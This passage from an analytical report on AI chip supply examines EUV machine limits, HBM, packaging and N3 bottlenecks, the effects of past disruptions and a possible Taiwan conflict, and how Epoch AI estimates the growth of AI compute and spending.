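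Dependence on a few suppliers also makes world capacity more vulnerable to misjudged demand. If one company plans capacity for the whole market and its estimate is typically off by 20%, world capacity will be off by the same amount. If ten equal companies make independent errors of that size, the typical error in the total is 20%/√10, or about 6%. But companies read the same market news and make similar mistakes, which reduces the protection that more suppliers offer. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the total would typically be off by about 15%.

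For suppliers of unequal size, the standard deviation of the total is *σ* × √(*s*<sub>1</sub>² + *s*<sub>2</sub>² + …), where *σ* is each supplier's standard deviation and *s* is its market share. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives the number of equally sized suppliers that would produce the same standard deviation.

| Stage | Market shares | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
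| Foundries, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4%, others 16.2% | 1.9 |
| Advanced logic from TSMC and Samsung, 2026 | TSMC about 91%, Samsung about 9% | 1.2 |
| HBM, third quarter of 2025 | SK Hynix 57%, Samsung 22%, Micron 21% | 2.4 |
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | 1 |

In advanced logic, then, the world is not much better protected against independent errors than it would be with a single supplier. TSMC's spending cuts in 2023 and 2024 are an example. The research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, says TSMC underestimated demand for years and will be unable to build enough capacity for at least two more years. No other foundry was large enough to make up the shortfall.

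### EUV machines as a ceiling

If every advanced chip needs EUV, the number of EUV machines limits how many AI chips the world can make. Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, estimated that limit on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026. He measured AI chips by the electrical power of the data centres they would fill, and based his figures on Nvidia's Rubin chips.

One gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. An N3 wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the N3 wafers alone need 1.1 million exposures. The N5 and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Patel assumed that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives

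75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

Making one gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines. Patel counted 250 to 300 machines already installed, and expected ASML to ship 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if every machine were used for them. For comparison, he cited OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goal of adding about 52 gigawatts a year by 2030.

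ASML's plans have since moved ahead of Patel's schedule. The company shipped 44 standard, or low-NA, EUV machines in 2025. In April 2026, ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 that year. By July, ASML (2026) had raised the figure to about 65 and planned to add 30% in 2027, with another 30% under study for 2028. That implies about 85 machines in 2027 and, if the second increase goes ahead, 110 in 2028. In October, the company said even this would not meet demand.

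ASML's longer-range plans have been less reliable. Evertiq reported an earlier plan to reach a capacity of 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, well above what ASML now expects to make in 2026. More recently, ITdaily's *ASML aims to produce 60 EUV machines in 2026* gave a target of 80 machines by 2028, which ASML's July plans would exceed in 2027.

Patel's estimate is most sensitive to the speed of the machines. Tom's Hardware lists rated speeds of 230 wafers an hour for ASML's current model and 260 for one due in early 2027, more than three times his figure. Rated speeds are based on a standard dose of light, but chip makers often use a larger one, which takes longer. Many installed machines are also older and slower. Even so, if the machines averaged 150 wafers an hour, the ceiling would be about 400 gigawatts. Patel said he had ignored improvements in speed for simplicity.

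Other assumptions make the ceiling too high. Chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers also need EUV, so AI will not get every machine. Engineers spend months reassembling and testing each machine at the fab after it ships, so most of those shipped in 2030 would add little that year. Leaving out 100 of the machines shipped in 2030 lowers Patel's figure to about 170 gigawatts.

ASML may also be able to expand faster than Patel expected. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that the company is cutting the time each machine spends in its cleanrooms from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. If parts arrived fast enough, the same cleanrooms could produce about 40% more machines. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that the first phase of a new site in Eindhoven will be ready in 2029, and that ASML will also upgrade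 machines already in use. Patel doubts its suppliers can keep up. Each machine has about 18 specialised mirrors and lenses, made mostly by Carl Zeiss, and he thinks fewer than a thousand people there make them.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested making AI chips in older 7 nm fabs. Dylan Patel replied that comparing chips by FLOP/s understates how much worse older chips are, because AI models run on many chips at once and lose time moving data between them. He cited a roughly 20-fold difference in performance between two generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper and Blackwell, on certain models. But he also said both generations use the same process node, so the example also suggests that better design could greatly improve chips from older fabs.

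If ASML meets its plans and then makes 110 EUV machines a year, the number installed would grow about 2.2-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Over the same four years, AI compute sold per quarter would grow 39-fold at Epoch AI's rate of 2.5x a year. The remaining factor of about 18 would have to come from faster machines, more computing power per exposure and a larger share of exposures for AI. If AI's share tripled, machine speed and computing power per exposure would together have to improve 1.6x a year. That is demanding, but the number of machines does not rule it out. Once AI uses most of the machines, however, its share cannot grow much further.

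The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that limits on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, if investment continues.

### What past shocks did to output

An earthquake of about magnitude 7.6 in central Taiwan in September 1999 cut power to the fabs in Hsinchu for several days. Most were close to normal output within about two weeks. World chip sales still grew 19% that year and 37% the next. Interruptions this short are hard to see in yearly totals. If fabs with a tenth of world capacity stop for two weeks, the year's output falls by only 0.4%.

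TSMC recovered faster in April 2024, when an earthquake of similar strength struck off Hualien, on the east coast. The company had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours and all of it by the end of the third day. It estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion, less than half a percent of that quarter's sales. A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost TSMC more, about NT$5.3 billion, because it struck closer to the advanced fabs in Tainan.

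Fire damage can take longer to repair. In March 2021 a fire damaged a cleanroom at the Japanese chip maker Renesas, which needed about three months to restore its earlier capacity. The fire worsened a shortage that had begun after carmakers misjudged demand and cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic. By the time car sales recovered, foundries had given that capacity to makers of computers and phones. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers built 7.7 million fewer vehicles in 2021 because of the shortage.

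Yet chip output grew strongly that year, with silicon area up 14% and sales up 26%, both to record levels. Total output can therefore reach a record while one kind of chip is in short supply, so an accurate forecast of the total may still mislead buyers of that kind. Long waits for new orders lasted well into 2022, and into 2023 for some car chips.

Export controls last longer than any of these shocks because governments can keep them in place for years. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced logic chips. ASML has never been able to ship EUV machines to China. In April 2025, the US government restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, but its revenue that quarter was still 69% higher than a year earlier.

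World output kept growing because buyers outside China wanted more AI chips than Nvidia could supply. The export controls had a much clearer effect on where computing power went than on total output. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Some of the gap between the two countries would probably exist without the controls, since American companies have also spent more.

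China continued to buy equipment for older nodes. It accounted for 42% of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2025, up from 27% in the second, according to the Taipei Times (2025). ASML expects that share to be about 20% in 2026. Tom's Hardware warns that the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could change ASML's business in China. Chinese companies are also developing their own machines. Patel expects them to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to produce them in quantity.

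### A conflict over Taiwan

The long record of chip output includes no war or blockade involving Taiwan, so a forecast based on it omits that risk. Under the random-walk model of transistor production, a year in which output halved would be about eight standard deviations below the average and so practically impossible, but the model does not account for the chance of a war.

A conflict could stop production even if it damaged no fabs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. A blockade could have a similar effect, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. It generates more than 40% of its electricity from natural gas but stores only enough gas for about eleven days.

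Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its yearly economic output. No past event is similar enough to test such an estimate.

If output had been growing 2.5x a year, a conflict that stopped 85% of AI chip production would return output to its level of about two years earlier. Recovery would take longer than two years, because new fabs in other countries would need three to five years to reach full output and would lack many of the engineers who know how to run them. If the conflict also destroyed 150 EUV machines, ASML would need more than two years to replace them at its 2026 rate. Existing AI chips outside Taiwan would keep running, so the stock of AI compute would nearly stop growing rather than collapse.

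New fabs outside Taiwan are reducing this exposure slowly. TSMC has said that about 30% of its capacity for N2 and newer nodes will be in Arizona once it completes the site it planned in 2025. Chips made there still need packaging, and TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports that TSMC did not expect to begin work on its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona until 2026.

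Forecasters can handle this risk by predicting output without a conflict and estimating the chance of a conflict separately. A hypothetical 2% annual chance would add up to nearly 10% over five years. Because a 90% range leaves only a 5% chance that output will fall below it, the lower end of a five-year range would then have to be a level of output that the world might reach during or after a conflict.

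## What an AI chip is made from and which part runs short

Each AI chip needs advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Even without a conflict, a shortage of one can limit how many AI chips the world makes, even if the others are plentiful. The defender's third premise is that AI compute follows chip output, but the output it refers to includes only advanced logic.

### How the parts fit together

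An HBM stack is usually eight or twelve memory dies on top of one another, and the processor reads from all its stacks at once. Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks, according to *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware).

In a CoWoS package, the logic dies and memory stacks sit on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The older version, CoWoS-S, uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which sets small silicon bridges into an organic layer and so allows larger packages.

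Epoch AI estimates that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip goes on sale. Packaging starts about eight weeks before that date. If a package fails, the manufacturer has to discard the dies and memory in it.

### The scarcest input sets the number

The number of working chips, *N*, is the smallest of three quantities, multiplied by the packaging yield:

*N* = *y*<sub>p</sub> × min(*L* × *D* × *y*<sub>d</sub> / *n*, *C* × *P*, *H* / *h*)

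The first term is the number of chips that the working logic dies can supply, where *L* is the number of logic wafers, *D* is the number of dies on each wafer, *y*<sub>d</sub> is the share of dies that work, and *n* is the number of dies per chip. In the second term, *C* is the number of CoWoS wafers and *P* is the number of packages that fit on each. In the third, *H* is the supply of HBM in gigabytes and *h* is the amount per chip. The packaging yield *y*<sub>p</sub> is outside the bracket because a failed package wastes all three inputs.

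Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, has 288 GB of HBM. Each of its two logic dies is close to the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, 26 by 33 mm. About 64 such dies fit on a wafer, allowing for a 3 mm unusable edge. Epoch AI puts typical yields at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, with large dies near the lower end. At a 65% yield, a wafer supplies about 42 working dies, enough for 21 chips.

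The two dies side by side measure 52 by 33 mm. Four HBM stacks, each 11 mm square, fit along each long edge, making the package about 52 by 55 mm. A CoWoS wafer fits 16 packages of that size in a regular grid. With a packaging yield of 95%, one logic wafer is enough for 19.8 finished chips and one CoWoS wafer for 15.2. Each finished chip uses 303 GB of HBM, including losses.

The table applies these figures to world supply in the fourth quarter of 2025, as if every wafer and gigabyte went to the B300. The logic figure covers only the N5 family, which the B300 uses. Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars, so the calculation converts it to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 per GB.

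| Input | World supply in the quarter | B300 chips it would be enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 640,000 wafers | 12.6 million |
| CoWoS | about 200,000 wafers | 3.0 million |
| HBM | $11.2 billion | 2.5 million |

The world could therefore have made about 2.5 million B300s, and more logic or packaging would not have raised that number. About 22% more HBM would have raised output to 3.0 million, where packaging would have become the limit. The order of the last two rows depends on the price of HBM. At $12 per GB, the same $11.2 billion buys enough for 3.1 million chips, so packaging would be slightly scarcer than HBM.

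AI chips share the supply of logic wafers with phones and PCs. Making 2.5 million B300s takes about 125,000 logic wafers, less than 12% of the quarter's output at 3 to 5 nm. AI chip designers can usually get more wafers by outbidding other customers. They can't do the same with packaging and HBM, because AI already uses most of both.

A higher packaging yield produces more chips from the same supplies, whichever input is scarce. Raising the yield from 95% to 98%, for example, produces about 3% more chips. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reports that the yield of TSMC's CoWoS packaging is already above 98%, so little further improvement is possible.

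### How Epoch AI measures component use

Epoch AI uses the same relationships in reverse. It starts with the chips that designers sold and works out which components they must have used. The estimates cover Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

The team takes the number of chips sold each quarter from its revenue-based sales estimates. To count the chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not sold, it divides the value of their inventories by the estimated production cost of a chip. This method could be tested in 2025, when export restrictions led Nvidia to write off $1.9 billion of H20 chips. At the estimated production cost, this equals 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that independent reports gave.

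The second step shifts component use to before the chips were sold. Because packaging starts about eight weeks before a sale, the team assigns two thirds of the HBM and CoWoS used in chips sold in a quarter to the previous quarter and one third to the same quarter. For logic, which TSMC finishes earlier, the team assigns 77% to the previous quarter.

Finally, the team compares this use with world supply. To estimate the supply of logic wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated wafer price, between $17,000 and $22,000 for N3, and adds an allowance for other foundries. It estimates HBM supply from memory makers' revenue and market shares, and CoWoS supply from press estimates of TSMC's capacity.

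Most of these inputs are ranges, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, as it does for chip sales. According to its *AI Chip Components*, it makes 10,000 random draws and reports the middle 90% of the results. In the first version of the study, Epoch AI drew each value independently, which lets high and low errors cancel out. If several inputs are off in the same direction, the true uncertainty is larger than the reported range.

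That first version found that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The later explorer gives a CoWoS share of roughly 80% to 85%. That range describes the last three quarters of 2025, when the share was 83%, 86% and 84%. The share was 99% in the first quarter, so the capacity-weighted average for the year is about 87%.

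The rest of the gap comes from the estimate of supply. The first version put capacity at between 580,000 and 625,000 wafers for the period from about November 2024 to November 2025. The explorer counts the calendar year, which leaves out two months of low capacity and includes a full December. Its figures for Nvidia, 377,000 wafers and a 58.5% share, imply a total of about 644,000. If the designers used 87% of that, or 560,000 wafers, their share of the earlier total would be between 90% and 97%. So Epoch AI's estimate of demand need not have changed.

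The figures for AI's share of advanced logic also vary slightly. The explorer's methodology gives about 7% for 2024 and 10% for 2025, while its announcement gives about 11% for both years. The share in 2025 was small by either figure.

Other analysts' estimates are mostly close to Epoch AI's. JPMorgan put Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, and Epoch AI puts it at 187,000. The gap is wider for Google in 2025, where JPMorgan's estimate is 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI's is 81,000, though JPMorgan's figure may include chips that Google's partner Broadcom makes for other companies. All these analysts rely on some of the same press reports and company statements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their estimates were independent.

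When the share is below 100%, the remainder includes capacity used by companies that Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta and Huawei, as well as unused capacity and errors in the estimates. A share below 100% therefore does not prove that capacity stood idle.

### Why memory takes so much money and silicon

Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the four designers' component costs in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, and logic's stayed at 13% to 14%. HBM's share at the end of 2025 could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if all the cost estimates are off in the least favourable way. Spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

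The main reason is that each chip carries more memory. The H100 had 80 GB, the H200 141 GB and the B300 288 GB. Newer memory is also faster. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped (the amount of data they can read per second) has grown 4.0x to 4.5x a year.

However, a component's share of the cost is a poor guide to its scarcity. Packaging limited production in late 2024, even though it made up less than a fifth of the cost.

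HBM also uses more silicon per bit than ordinary memory. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the next generation. At three to one, the 288 GB of HBM in a B300 takes as much capacity as 864 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each.

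Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits that customers want in 2026. Making that much HBM would take about 22% of DRAM wafer capacity if each HBM bit uses three times as much capacity as an ordinary DRAM bit, or 28% if the ratio rises to four. A memory maker can expand HBM output quickly by converting lines, but it gives up three or four bits of ordinary DRAM for each extra bit of HBM.

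The same ratio limits how much a fall in phone and PC sales can help. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% drop in consumer shipments would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But that figure counts bits of ordinary memory, and the freed wafers could make only a third as many bits of HBM, or about 27% of demand.

### From packaging to memory to N3

Packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS packaging supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Epoch AI warns that the estimate for early 2025 is fragile, because many of its simulations put demand above available supply. But TSMC's C.C. Wei repeatedly said that CoWoS was sold out, which supports the finding.

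TSMC then nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in a year, because a packaging line is simpler than a fab and takes less time to equip. Some stocks of CoWoS-S packages built up in mid-2025, while CoWoS-L stayed in short supply because of demand for Blackwell.

By then HBM had become the main constraint. The four designers' share of HBM supply rose from 64% at the end of 2024 to 85% in the following quarter and 97% at the end of 2025. Export controls caused part of the first jump. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before US restrictions took effect at the end of December 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month. Once the rules closed that market, more of the supply went to American designers, whose newer chips needed far more memory.

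The HBM shortage continues, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected it to last through 2027. Epoch AI also reported that customers had offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines those lines need. Memory makers also have less reason to favour HBM than before. Chiam and colleagues note that ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that it earns about as much as HBM or more, at least until suppliers and buyers renegotiate HBM contracts for 2027.

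In 2026, N3 wafers became scarce as well. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, Wei said in January that cloud companies had told him TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and not to worry about their power supply. Before 2026, most AI chips had used the N5 family, while phones and PCs used most of the N3 capacity. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and v8, and Amazon's Trainium3 all use N3, so demand for N3 wafers from all three companies rose at about the same time.

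Chiam and colleagues project that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares cover a single node and include the CPUs and network chips in AI servers, whereas Epoch AI's 12% for 2025 covers all production at 3 to 5 nm and excludes those chips. Both sets of figures can be right, but comparing them directly would greatly exaggerate how fast AI's use of advanced logic is growing.

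Phones are the most likely source of additional N3 wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that if TSMC moved a quarter of the 437,000 wafers planned for phones in 2026 to AI, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. That is about six Rubin chips per wafer, compared with 20 in the B300 example, probably because yields are lower and each Rubin system also needs other N3 chips.

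Those 700,000 Rubin chips would also need about 200 million GB of HBM, nearly 5% of the 2026 demand implied by the same analysis. If their packages were as large as the B300's, they would take about 46,000 CoWoS wafers, or roughly two weeks of 2026 capacity. The extra logic dies would go unused without that memory and packaging.

The shortages overlapped. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described packaging as tight but easing, and argued that TSMC had no reason to build more CoWoS capacity than its N3 output could use. Four months later, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September, N3, N2 and CoWoS were all in short supply, according to Chen (2026), *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*.

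New customers explain part of the reversal. Processors for ordinary servers have begun to use advanced packaging too, and some of that work is moving to the packaging companies ASE and Amkor because TSMC's lines are full. The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts that combined demand for similar packaging from the two companies will reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 level (聯合新聞網, *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*). Amazon also plans to package some Trainium3 chips with EMIB, Intel's alternative to CoWoS, in the first half of 2027.

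Several inputs may be scarce at once because companies plan them together. A supplier that expects another part to limit production won't build much more than that part allows. All three terms then stay close in size, and a modest change in demand or yield can change which is smallest.

The three-term model also leaves out inputs that could become the limit. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) names ABF substrates, the boards underneath the packages, as another bottleneck, but substrate prices in Taiwan were well below their 2022 peak, which suggests a milder shortage. Testing could also become the limit. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

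### Capacity in 2026 and 2027

The monthly CoWoS figures below come from analysts and the press. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware cited estimates of more than 106,000 wafers a month for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. That month, Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) cited figures from the Taiwanese newspaper China Times of more than 130,000 and 200,000 for the same two years. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes a similar figure for 2027 to market talk.

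| Input and period | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS, end of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month | Press estimates used by Epoch AI |
| CoWoS, 2026 | More than 106,000 to more than 130,000 wafers a month | Press estimates |
| CoWoS, 2027 | 200,000–227,000 wafers a month | Press estimates |
| CoWoS demand at TSMC, 2027 | 180,000 wafers a month | DIGITIMES forecast |
| HBM sales, 2025 | $35 billion | Micron's estimate |
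| HBM sales, fourth quarter of 2025 | $11.2 billion | Epoch AI estimate |
| N3, fourth quarter of 2025 | 385,000–400,000 wafers | SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimates |
| N3, third quarter of 2026 | 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue | Company figure |

The press estimates imply that CoWoS capacity will grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1 in 2027, depending on which figures a forecaster combines. The estimates may also refer to different points in the year. Focus Taiwan reports only TSMC's general assurance that it will provide enough CoWoS capacity for its customers.

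Slow deliveries of packaging equipment could delay these plans. Chen's July report gives delivery times of at least seven to nine months, and Tom's Hardware reports that they rose from between three and six months to as much as eight. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it works with equipment suppliers well in advance. Yet Tom's Hardware quotes TSMC executive Cliff Hou as saying that the company's expected equipment needs had by then reached 1.9 times the original estimate.

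Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026) reports that N3 made up 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If wafers kept the same share of TSMC's total sales, N3 revenue rose about 28% from the previous quarter, while N5 revenue was roughly flat. N3 revenue roughly doubled from a year earlier, to about $13 billion. Higher prices probably contributed to that growth, so the number of wafers grew by less.

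Packages are also getting larger, so the number of CoWoS wafers is an unreliable measure of the number of chips. 张 reports that TSMC is already producing packages five times the largest area it can print in one exposure, compared with about 3.3 times for the B300, and is developing packages of nine and 14 times that area. A wafer would hold only about nine of the five-times packages, and two or three of the 14-times ones. Doubling CoWoS capacity could therefore leave the number of chips unchanged, although each larger chip would do more work.

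### Consequences for forecasting

AI chips use so little of the world's silicon that their output hardly affects the total. The explorer's estimates imply that the four designers used about 380,000 advanced logic wafers in 2025, or 42 million square inches. That is 0.3% of the silicon area that suppliers shipped that year, so doubling those wafers would have raised the total by only 0.3%. HBM would have added more, but memory makers can convert existing DRAM lines to HBM, so even a large increase in HBM need not raise total area.

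A forecaster who tracks the component that limits chip output can still be wrong if a different one becomes scarcest. In the invented example below, packaging is the scarcest input at first, but its supply grows fastest. Each column shows how many chips could be made with the available supply of one input.

| Year | Packaging, growing 1.8x | HBM, growing 1.5x | Logic, growing 1.3x | Chips made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
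| 0 | 100 | 120 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 180 | 180 | 260 | 180 |
| 2 | 324 | 270 | 338 | 270 |
| 3 | 583 | 405 | 439 | 405 |
| 4 | 1,050 | 608 | 571 | 571 |

Output grows 1.8x in the first year, 1.5x in each of the next two, and 1.4x in the fourth. Extending the first year's rate would give 1,050 chips in year 4, nearly twice the actual number. This overestimate occurs even though every input grows at a constant rate. If those rates continue, output eventually grows at the rate of the slowest-growing input.

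Suppliers respond to shortages by investing more in the scarce part, so growth can speed up again. How long this takes depends on the part. Packaging capacity can nearly double within a year, but a new N3 fab takes several years. A forecast based on how quickly the packaging shortage eased in 2025 would therefore be too optimistic about N3.

AI chip production can also grow by using a larger share of an existing input. If AI's share of TSMC's N3 wafers rises from 60% to 86%, the number available for AI grows 1.43x even if TSMC adds no capacity. Taking the remaining 14% would multiply it by only 1.16 more. After that, AI's supply of N3 wafers can grow no faster than total N3 output.

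## Why AI computing power has grown faster than chip output

The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown many times faster than the world's output of silicon. Better chips account for part of the gap. Much of the rest comes from buyers shifting money, wafers and memory from other uses to AI, and that kind of growth stops once little is left to shift.

### Reconciling 3.3x with 2.5x

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. In October, Epoch AI put growth at about 2.5x a year since 2024, after roughly 6x in 2023. Both estimates describe growth in new capacity rather than in the total stock, and they differ mainly in the years they cover. The January headline refers to total available capacity, but Epoch AI fitted the trend line to the number of H100 equivalents sold each quarter.

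Growth was very uneven over those years. In the data behind the January estimate, Nvidia's sales in H100e rose only 8% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022. Combined sales of Nvidia and Google chips then grew 5.9x over the next year, as the H100 replaced its predecessor, the A100, and 2.9x over the year after that. A trend line through the whole period averages these rates into one.

A change in coverage may raise the January figure further. The data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI says the effect on the growth rate should be minimal because these companies made up less than 10% of production at that point. But its table shows them supplying 25% of the H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024. That share is probably too high, because the table spreads Amazon's sales evenly over 2024, although its Trainium2 chip became available only late in the year. Even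 so, unless the three companies had sold almost nothing before 2024, adding them in one quarter makes growth look faster than it was.

Estimates of the stock of AI computing power also depend on which date they describe. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure of more than 15 million H100e to 8 January 2026, but the detailed sales data then ran only to about October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* later put cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two.

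| What Epoch AI's data measure | Period | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Flow: H100e sold per quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3 |
| Flow: H100e sold per quarter | 2023 | about 6 |
| Flow: H100e sold per quarter | since 2024 | about 2.5 |
| Stock: all H100e sold so far | September 2024–September 2025 | 3.3 |
| Stock: Nvidia chips only | since 2019 | about 2.3 |

The fourth row comes from adding up the January table, which gives 5.0 million H100e in September 2024 and 16.5 million a year later. Its match with the first row is a coincidence. The stock was still small compared with new sales, so it grew faster than sales did. Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia is lower because it includes several years before the boom.

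For a forecast, 2.5x is the better starting point because the 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and a new generation of chips. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

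Basing H100e on 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic usually makes little difference, because most chips are twice as fast in 8-bit. Google's TPU v4 is an exception. It is no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit, so it counts as 0.14 H100e by the 8-bit measure and 0.28 by the 16-bit one.

A move to 4-bit arithmetic would have a larger effect. Nvidia's B300 is about three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, while the H100 has no 4-bit mode. For work that tolerates 4-bit precision, a B300 could replace about 7.6 H100s, but it counts as only 2.5 H100 equivalents.

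The H100e measure does not include memory. The H200 counts as one H100e, although it has far more memory than the H100. The B200 and B300 also have the same H100e value, but Epoch AI estimates that buyers pay $37,000 for a B200 and $43,000 for a B300. The extra $6,000 buys more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, neither of which raises the chip's H100e value.

This matters most for inference, the running of a trained model. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chips have to read much of the model from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index therefore includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6x in a year, according to *Data Insights*. Computing capacity in 8-bit terms grew 2.6x. A forecaster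 who used H100e to estimate growth in the number of AI agents the world can run would get a much lower rate than one who used the index.

Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips from its count. This has little effect while growth is fast, because in a stock that grows 2.5x a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of the total. If growth slowed to 1.4x a year and stayed there, they would eventually make up 26%, and a count that ignored retirements would overstate the computing power in use.

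### Spending and price-performance

Growth in AI compute equals growth in spending on chips times growth in price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys. Epoch AI's January table lists the H100e and estimated cost of each quarter's chips, so both factors can be calculated for two periods. The 2023 figures cover only Nvidia and Google.

| | Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
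| Spending per quarter | $2.8 billion to $12.6 billion | $20.1 billion to $51.2 billion |
| Cost per H100e | $31,100 to $23,600 | $21,700 to $13,100 |
| Growth in spending per year | 4.5x | 1.87x |
| Growth in price-performance per year | 1.32x | 1.40x |
| Growth in AI compute per year | 5.9x | 2.6x |

The slowdown after 2023 came entirely from spending. Nvidia's accounts show the same slowdown. According to You and colleagues, its revenue from AI computing hardware was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023, then grew 3.4x to $38.9 billion and 2.6x to $102.3 billion in the next two years.

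Price-performance has been much steadier, but the estimate has weaknesses. Epoch AI uses the same price for a chip model in every quarter, so all the measured improvement comes from buyers switching models. The estimate misses price changes for individual models, such as the reported cuts that brought the H100 down to between $20,000 and $23,000 in 2024. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, Epoch AI uses what the companies pay suppliers, which is far less than Nvidia charges for similar computing power. A shift towards those chips would therefore look like technical progress. This does not seem to have mattered much so far, because price-performance improved 1.38x a year for Nvidia's chips alone.

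*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) reports that the performance of the largest AI supercomputers grew about 2.5x a year, while the cost of their hardware roughly doubled each year.

Spending has a limit, though nobody knows exactly what it is. Buyers were spending about $205 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025. If spending grew 1.87x a year, it would pass $1 trillion a year in early 2028 and $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's current economic output, around the end of 2031.

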